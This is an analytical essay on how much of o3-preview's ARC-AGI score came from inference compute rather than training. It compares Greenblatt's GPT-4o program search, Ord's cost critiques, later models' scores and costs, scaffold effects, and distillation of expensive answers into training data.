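In ARC Prize's announcement of the o3-preview result, Chollet argued that the jump could not have come from compute alone: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Six months earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had used a very large amount of compute with GPT-4o on the same kind of puzzle. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes a method with these steps.

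1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and as text, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning. The prompt is about 30,000 tokens long.
2. Have it write about 5,000 Python programs, each of which tries to carry out the hidden rule.
3. Run every program on the puzzle's example pairs.
4. Take the 12 most promising programs that fail, show GPT-4o what they actually produced, and have it write about 3,000 corrected versions.
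5. Take a majority vote among the programs that get all the examples right, and submit the most common outputs.

With three submissions per puzzle, this approach solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 points. With two submissions, it solved 48%. ARC Prize verified a version with fewer samples at 43% on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o answering directly scored 5%, and at 42% on the public set, where GPT-4o answering directly scored 9%. On the semi-private puzzles, a large inference budget and a good method therefore added 38 points without any change to the model.

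Before revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, or 10 for each tenfold increase. Better prompts reduced the number of programs needed. Greenblatt estimated that his first prompt would have needed 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%, compared with about 4,000 for his best one.

The checker discarded programs that failed the examples, so the final vote was usually among programs with some evidence in their favour. It also showed GPT-4o how its programs had failed, and revising them raised the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that the same gain without revision would have required 100,000 programs per puzzle. He did not report a score for a vote among unchecked programs, so the effect of discarding the failures can't be calculated separately.

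Every puzzle comes with examples, so a checker can use them without seeing the answer. But checking is so effective on ARC-AGI that even systems without a language model solve many puzzles. Entrants in the 2020 competition mechanically searched combinations of simple operations and tested them on the examples. Together, the entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, though the best single entry solved only about 20%. Greenblatt replied to this kind of objection that a few thousand random Python programs would not solve the puzzles, so GPT-4o must already have been writing programs close to the right one.

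Chollet regarded the method as a form of program search guided by a language model. In a reply that a commenter quoted below Greenblatt's post, he wrote that the number of possible programs grows explosively and that a language model's intuition helps make the search manageable. On this view, Greenblatt gave GPT-4o a search and a checker that it lacked, as well as more compute.

If a checker is allowed, Chollet's claim is too strong for scores up to about 50%. He and his colleagues had estimated in their report on the 2024 competition that a method like Greenblatt's would reach even 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's own trend gives a similar order of magnitude. He scored 43% with 2,048 programs, and at that trend reaching 85% would take 14 more doublings, or about 34 million programs. But Greenblatt expected the trend to fail in fewer than ten more doublings, so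 nobody knows whether the method would reach 85%.

In practice, o3-preview was far more efficient. If each program took 500 tokens, 100 million programs would use 50 billion tokens per puzzle, nearly 900 times as many as o3-preview's larger run. ARC Prize's public leaderboard limited every entry to $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each, and o3-preview's smaller run met this limit at o1's token price. The best leaderboard entry built on a chat model, Jeremy Berman's, scored 53.6%. According to ARC Prize, Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, tested them on the examples, and used the best as the basis for new ones. o3-preview scored 22 points higher without a hand-built search, though some of that lead may come from its training on ARC puzzles.

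### Ord's objection about cost

The launch chart plotted o1's and o3-preview's scores against cost per puzzle. Ord objected in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that ARC Prize had never tested the two models at the same cost, though many readers had concluded from the chart that o3-preview was much better. o3-preview's points were higher but also much further to the right, and the logarithmic cost axis made the large difference in spending look small. The smaller o3-preview run used 15 times as many tokens as o1's most expensive run, and the larger one used about 2,600 times as many.

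Ord connected the points for each group of models and thought o3-preview probably did better for its cost than o1. He considered this weak evidence because the lines should flatten as scores rise and because an unknown part of the improvement came from training on ARC puzzles.

Fifteen attempts by o1 at high effort on each of the 100 puzzles would have used about as many tokens as o3-preview's smaller run. At ARC Prize's figure of $1.31 per attempt, this direct comparison would have cost about $2,000. A vote among the 15 attempts could have replaced the extrapolations from o1's three effort levels. Ord suggested that OpenAI had probably made comparisons at overlapping budgets internally, but it has not published any.

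In April 2025, Ord revisited the chart and was less impressed. ARC Prize had started using o1-pro's price for o3-preview, which raised the cost of the smaller run from $20 to $200 per puzzle. On the revised chart, Ord found o3-preview barely above o1's trend, and thought training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the rest.

Only o3-preview's assumed price had changed, and the effect is easy to see if o1's two slopes are extended to each cost.

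| Price used for o3-preview | Cost per puzzle | o1's expected score, lower slope | o1's expected score, higher slope | o3-preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's | $20 | 49% | 69% | 75.7% |
| o1-pro's | $200 | 63% | 99% | 75.7% |
| o3-pro's (ARC Prize's current choice) | $26 | 50% | 73% | 75.7% |

At $200, o3-preview could be well above or well below o1's trend, though no real model would follow the higher slope to 99%. At the current price, it is again above both lines, by 3 or 25 points. Since the price was only a guess about what OpenAI might charge, the first row is the most useful for comparing the models. It uses the same price per token for both, so it effectively compares them at equal token counts.

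After OpenAI released o3, Ord compared its score at medium effort with o1's 30.7%. The released model scored 22 points higher than o1, about half of the 45-point gain that o3-preview had made with six attempts. He found the smaller gain impressive because the released model cost so much less.

### Guided search or plain sampling

Chollet suspected that o3-preview used its tokens in a new way, though he said he was speculating because OpenAI had not explained how the system worked. He thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, backtracking when one failed, while a separate evaluator model rated how promising each one was. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. Such a search could explain why a single puzzle took tens of millions of tokens. If he was right, the evaluator and the search procedure would account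 for some of the score.

OpenAI's Nat McAleese gave a simpler account, calling o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and saying that OpenAI had built o3 by scaling up that training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, he credited this scaling for o3's large improvement over o1. His colleague Brandon McKinzie added that OpenAI had used the first prompt format he thought looked clean, so o3-preview's score did not depend on elaborate prompts like Greenblatt's.

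The token counts fit this simpler description. Interconnects pointed out that about 55,000 tokens per attempt is a plausible length for a single chain of thought, so 1,024 separate attempts and a vote would explain the total. The attempts were also equally long in both runs, as expected if OpenAI changed only the number of attempts. This does not rule out a search within each attempt. ARC Prize still listed o3-preview as using search in January 2025, and later wrote that outsiders could not be sure which methods each company used.

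The dispute hardly matters for the last 11.8 points, because both runs used the same model and only the number of attempts grew. It matters more for the 75.7% score. If McAleese's description is complete, reinforcement learning taught the model itself to explore and correct its ideas. But if Chollet is right, o1 might have gained some of the same points from a similar search and evaluator.

### What each step can be credited to

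The table follows the semi-private scores from GPT-4o to o3-preview's larger run, using the launch chart's figures for o1.

| Step | What changed | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 at low effort: 5% to 25% | Reasoning training, longer answers and possibly the base model | The combined effect of these changes | How much came from each one |
| o1 at low effort to high effort: 25% to 32% | About three times as many tokens | A modest gain from longer reasoning | The size of the gain, since 7 points on 100 puzzles could be chance |
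| o1 at high effort to o3-preview with 6 attempts: 32% to 75.7% | A newer model, attempts 2.5 times as long, six attempts per puzzle, and training on about 300 ARC puzzles | A substantial contribution from a better model, since the released o3 also beat o1's trend without direct ARC training | The exact split, because nobody published a run of o1 with 335,000 tokens or of o3-preview without the ARC training |
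| o3-preview with 6 attempts to 1,024 attempts: 75.7% to 87.5% | About 170 times as many attempts of the same length | A gain from inference compute alone | The rule for choosing an answer, and whether o1 would have gained as much |

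## Checking whether later models reach the same scores with less compute

o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Later models show whether that score still takes so much compute. If a newer model reaches it with a small fraction of the budget, training has replaced the extra attempts. If every newer model needs a similar budget, the gain was only rented, because users must pay for the extra compute again with every question.

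This test holds the score fixed and compares how much compute each model needs to reach it, unlike a compute-matched comparison. It can show whether later models could do without o3-preview's many attempts, but not how much of o3-preview's own score came from them. Any gain credited to "training" could come from a better base model, more reasoning training, or more practice on the same kind of puzzle.

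### ARC-AGI-1 scores after o3

ARC Prize kept testing new models on ARC-AGI-1 and publishing what each run cost.

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | about $4,560 |
| Released o3, high effort | April 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 70.2% | $4.78 |
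| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 95.0% | $0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

For most of 2025, the gain seemed to depend on spending more on inference compute. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 5 points higher than the released o3 at almost the same cost. On 100 puzzles, a difference of that size could be chance. GPT-5 Pro cost nine times as much as GPT-5 and still scored lower than o3-preview had with six attempts.

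GPT-5.2 Pro passed o3-preview's score in December 2025 at about 1/390 of the estimated cost, and GPT-5.5 then scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro at a sixteenth of GPT-5.2 Pro's cost. The closest match to o3-preview's score is the 88.0% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored at low effort for $0.67, reported in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

By November 2026, the test could no longer separate the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4 at 98.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.5%, the same as o3-preview.

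Extra reasoning also adds much less than it once did. Opus 4.8 gained 4.5 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, and gaining the last half point more than doubled the cost. Its successor scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). These models solve nearly all the puzzles at their cheaper settings, so more compute can add little to their scores.

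### Fewer tokens or lower prices

Cost per puzzle is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so it can fall even if a model uses just as many tokens. o3's cost fell this way after OpenAI cut its price in June 2025. A lower cost is therefore evidence that training has replaced inference compute only if the number of tokens has fallen too.

For ARC-AGI-1, the costs alone show that Opus 4.8 must have used far fewer tokens than o3-preview's larger run, which used 57 million per puzzle. If Opus 4.8 had used that many for $0.67 per puzzle, each million would have cost about 1.2 cents. Anthropic charges $50 per million tokens for Fable 5 output. Even for text that the later Fable 5.1 has already read and stored, it charges $0.25 per million. At that rate, $0.67 would buy only 2.7 million tokens, about a twentieth of what o3-preview used.

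Opus 4.8 may do more arithmetic per token than o3-preview did, but it would have to do more than twenty times as much to make up for the smaller number of tokens. Qwen3.8-27B makes that even less likely. It performs at most about 54 billion operations per token, excluding attention, by the rule of two operations per parameter. Even if it wrote as many as a million tokens per puzzle, it would use less compute than o3-preview unless o3-preview had fewer than 500 million active parameters, which is implausibly few for OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

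The saving is less clear in comparisons between the newest models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens, but Anthropic had cut the price of stored text. Without that cut, the cost would have risen by 64%, from $3.14 to $5.16. Most of the increase in inference compute therefore does not show up in the 20% rise in cost.

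OpenAI's next model seems to have moved in the other direction. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task. It also tied with Fable 5.1 on a separate index of coding agents, at about 60% of the cost and with fewer tokens than any other agent. These comparisons are at equal scores, but between different companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. Those times come from simulations and depend partly on how fast OpenAI can serve each model, so they don't measure the difference in compute.

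### Ord's forecast

In January 2025, Ord estimated for Forethought how long o3-preview's score would take to become affordable. The model's larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle at the price then in use, while an untrained person would solve a puzzle for about $3. Ord used Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends would cut costs about fourfold per year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. His best guess was that AI would take years, but less than six, to beat o3-preview's score at human-level cost.

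GPT-5.5 did so at $0.73 by early June 2026, less than 18 months after the o3-preview announcement. If the cost of reaching the score had fallen fourfold per year, it would have been only about eight times cheaper by then. The actual decline was faster, but how much faster depends on the price assumed for o3-preview and on which of its two runs is used as the starting point.

| o3-preview run | Cost per puzzle at o3-pro's price | Cost at released o3's price after the cut | How much cheaper Opus 4.8 was at low effort |
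|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 attempts, 87.5% | $4,560 | $456 | 6,800 or 680 times |
| 6 attempts, 75.7% | $26 | $2.60 | about 40 or 4 times |

The first row is the fairer comparison because the scores are nearly equal. But it starts from a run in which 170 times as much compute had added only 12 points, so a large part of the saving came from no longer needing that inefficient last step. In the second row, Opus 4.8 was cheaper and also scored 12 points higher, so those ratios understate the improvement.

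Ord had warned that the historical rate for training might be a poor guide to inference, and the rate he used was much too slow for this benchmark. But he was right that the jump from o1's 32% to o3-preview's 87.5% did not represent three months of ordinary progress. Ten months later, GPT-5 Pro still scored well below o3-preview, even at nearly $5 per puzzle.

### Practice on the benchmark

Later models might also have been trained more on ARC-AGI puzzles. Hundreds of the puzzles have been public for years, and companies have an obvious reason to train on similar ones. If so, training replaced inference compute mainly for puzzles of this kind, and the saving would be a poor guide to the saving on other tasks.

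Memorising the older puzzles can't explain scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, although practice on the format would help with both versions. In ARC Prize's June 2025 results, the released o3 scored 6.5% on it at $0.83 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 later scored 85.0% at $1.87, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62, so a high score again became much cheaper once another model matched it.

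In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, though the same model had solved 95% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less than a dollar each. Its low-cost success on those static puzzles did not carry over to a new kind of task. This doesn't prove that its training was narrow, because exploring a game takes abilities that a static puzzle doesn't.

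The published costs are also limited. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This excludes o3-preview's larger run, which exceeds that limit at every price used for it. The leaderboard's notes also mention provisional estimates based on a different model's price, so o3-preview is not the only system with a stand-in price.

### The same model in two test setups

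By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, but its score depended heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Its best score was 99.9% with a second scaffold, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

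With the second scaffold, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both. A later run can therefore use less compute because the software around the model changed, without any further training. Anyone who treats falling token counts as evidence of better training should check that the scaffold stayed the same.

OpenAI had already shown a similar effect with the previous model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression. The model's score in ARC Prize's list is 7.8%.

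| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The newer model, Astra, leads Sol by 55 to 62 points within each column. Comparing across columns would give a gain of 92 points from Sol's lower score to Astra's higher one, or 24 points from Sol's higher score to Astra's lower one. OpenAI ran Sol's 38.3% test with its own scaffold, so the test settings in the second column may not match exactly. Chollet considered such differences acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

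### Answering without written reasoning

A more direct way to test what a model learned in training is to make it answer without writing any reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can do only limited computation. If a newer model does better under this restriction, longer reasoning can't be the cause.

Written reasoning still makes a large difference, even on fairly easy problems. On a set of 907 school competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solves about 45% when it must answer immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. So about half of its successes don't depend on written reasoning.

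A model that answers immediately can still use extra inference compute. Opus 4.5's score rises from 45% to 51% if the prompt contains filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. Repeating the problem several times has a similar effect. The model writes no reasoning, but it can do useful computation while it processes the additional text. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator also has to keep the prompt length the same.

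Hagendorff (2025), who designed a benchmark for the reasoning a model does internally between tokens, argues that reasoning training teaches models to avoid large internal steps and spread their reasoning over many tokens. If so, better immediate answers more likely come from a better base model than from reasoning training.

Turning the reasoning setting off is a weaker test, because the model can still write out its steps elsewhere. When Opus 4.5 worked on FrontierMath with thinking off but Python available, it used long comments in its programs as a chain of thought. Its score hardly fell, but that is little evidence of what it could do without reasoning.

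GPT-6 Astra's results with reasoning off have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives it 45 points on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models without reasoning is 7. Astra wrote 12 million tokens for the whole index and the median model wrote 11 million, so longer output explains almost none of its lead. At maximum effort, Astra scored 53 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. If these scores all use the same version of the index, Astra with reasoning off came within two points of Sol at maximum effort. The versions may differ, since Fable 5.1's published score fell from 65 to 53 within about a week.

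With a scaffold that preserved its earlier work, Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning off and 99.9% at high effort. The run without reasoning cost more, at $23,457 compared with $18,817. Reasoning adds tokens to each step, but it may have reduced the total for the task by helping the model avoid unnecessary moves.

### Cost compared with a person's wage

All these comparisons hold the task constant, but newer models use much of their compute on tasks that older models could not complete at all. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that cost per task is misleading in such cases, because a larger task would also cost more if a person did it. It proposes measuring the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. These invented numbers show the difference, assuming a person is paid $100 an hour.

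| | Older model | Newer model, first case | Newer model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task it can usually complete | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Cost of the AI's work | $5 | $40 | $400 |
| Cost of a person's work | $100 | $800 | $800 |
| AI's cost as a share of the person's | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Cost per task rises in both cases, but only the second is inference scaling as Redwood Research uses the term. In the first case, the model does more work at the same rate, and nothing prevents the next model from doing the same. In the second, the AI's cost has grown tenfold as a share of the human cost, and one more doubling would make the AI as expensive as the person.

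Redwood Research expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task up to some length. Beyond that, cost rises faster, and doubling the length of task the model can complete might take eight times as much compute. A better model extends the range in which cost stays proportional to length. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but that results such as the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on much more compute relative to human cost.

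The charts use invented data, so they illustrate this argument but aren't evidence for it. A reader proposed a test using METR's tasks, whose lengths are measured by how long people take to complete them. If the cost of running models on these tasks doubles faster than the length of task the models can complete, then running the models is getting more expensive relative to paying people to do the same work.

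In a related test, AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task and estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, they could complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. That is an eightfold increase over about 14 months under the same token limit, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of human work fell by about seven eighths.

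This result favours Redwood Research's view, but only for one field. Newer models may also have used more of their allowance than older ones, and AISI's estimate is sensitive to new results. In November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months.

Ord's concern about cost and Redwood Research's measure lead to the same conclusion on ARC-AGI-1, because the puzzles don't get larger. At $4,560 per puzzle, o3-preview cost about 1,500 times as much as a person, so its last 12 points count as inference scaling by either standard. Opus 4.8 costs $0.67 per puzzle, less than a quarter as much as a person.

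High scores on ARC-AGI-3 can still be expensive. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game attempted and another $5 for each one completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid testers for more than 1,000 completed games. The public version has 25 games, so people were cheaper unless the hidden set is about forty times as large.

Ord's stricter standard required a curve that rises faster with compute or levels off at a higher score, so a lower price alone would not meet it. The later ARC-AGI-1 results meet the second condition. The released o3 and o3-pro levelled off at about 60%, Opus 4.8 at about 92%, and Opus 5 at 97.5%.

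### Turning expensive answers into training data

Developers can reach the same score with less inference compute by training the next model on answers that took a lot of compute to produce and passed a check, as the commenter Peter pointed out in his reply to Ord. How much compute this saves overall depends on how many questions the new model answers.

A model that solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts needs about 100 attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success. If training on the successful solutions raises its success rate to 63%, one attempt works as well as 100 did before. Making 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 training problems takes 10 million attempts, but the new model saves 99 attempts on every question it answers afterward. Not counting the compute used for the training itself, the savings make up for those 10 million attempts after about 101,000 questions.

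In this case, the extra inference compute is used only once, during training. Training on only 1,000 worked solutions gave the s1 model a large gain on AIME, although its answers also became longer. DeepSeek similarly used a reasoning model's output to train V3.

The method requires a reliable way to check answers, and the model must solve a problem at least occasionally. The examples in each ARC puzzle provide a partial check, but many professional tasks have nothing comparable. The method also doesn't help with problems like the ten from FrontierMath that GPT-5 never solved in more than 100 runs, because there would be no correct solutions to learn from.

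OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 learned from o3-preview's attempts. Better base models, more reasoning training or practice on similar puzzles could also have produced the later scores. The ARC-AGI-1 results show that training replaced most of o3-preview's inference compute on those puzzles, but they don't show which kind of training was responsible.
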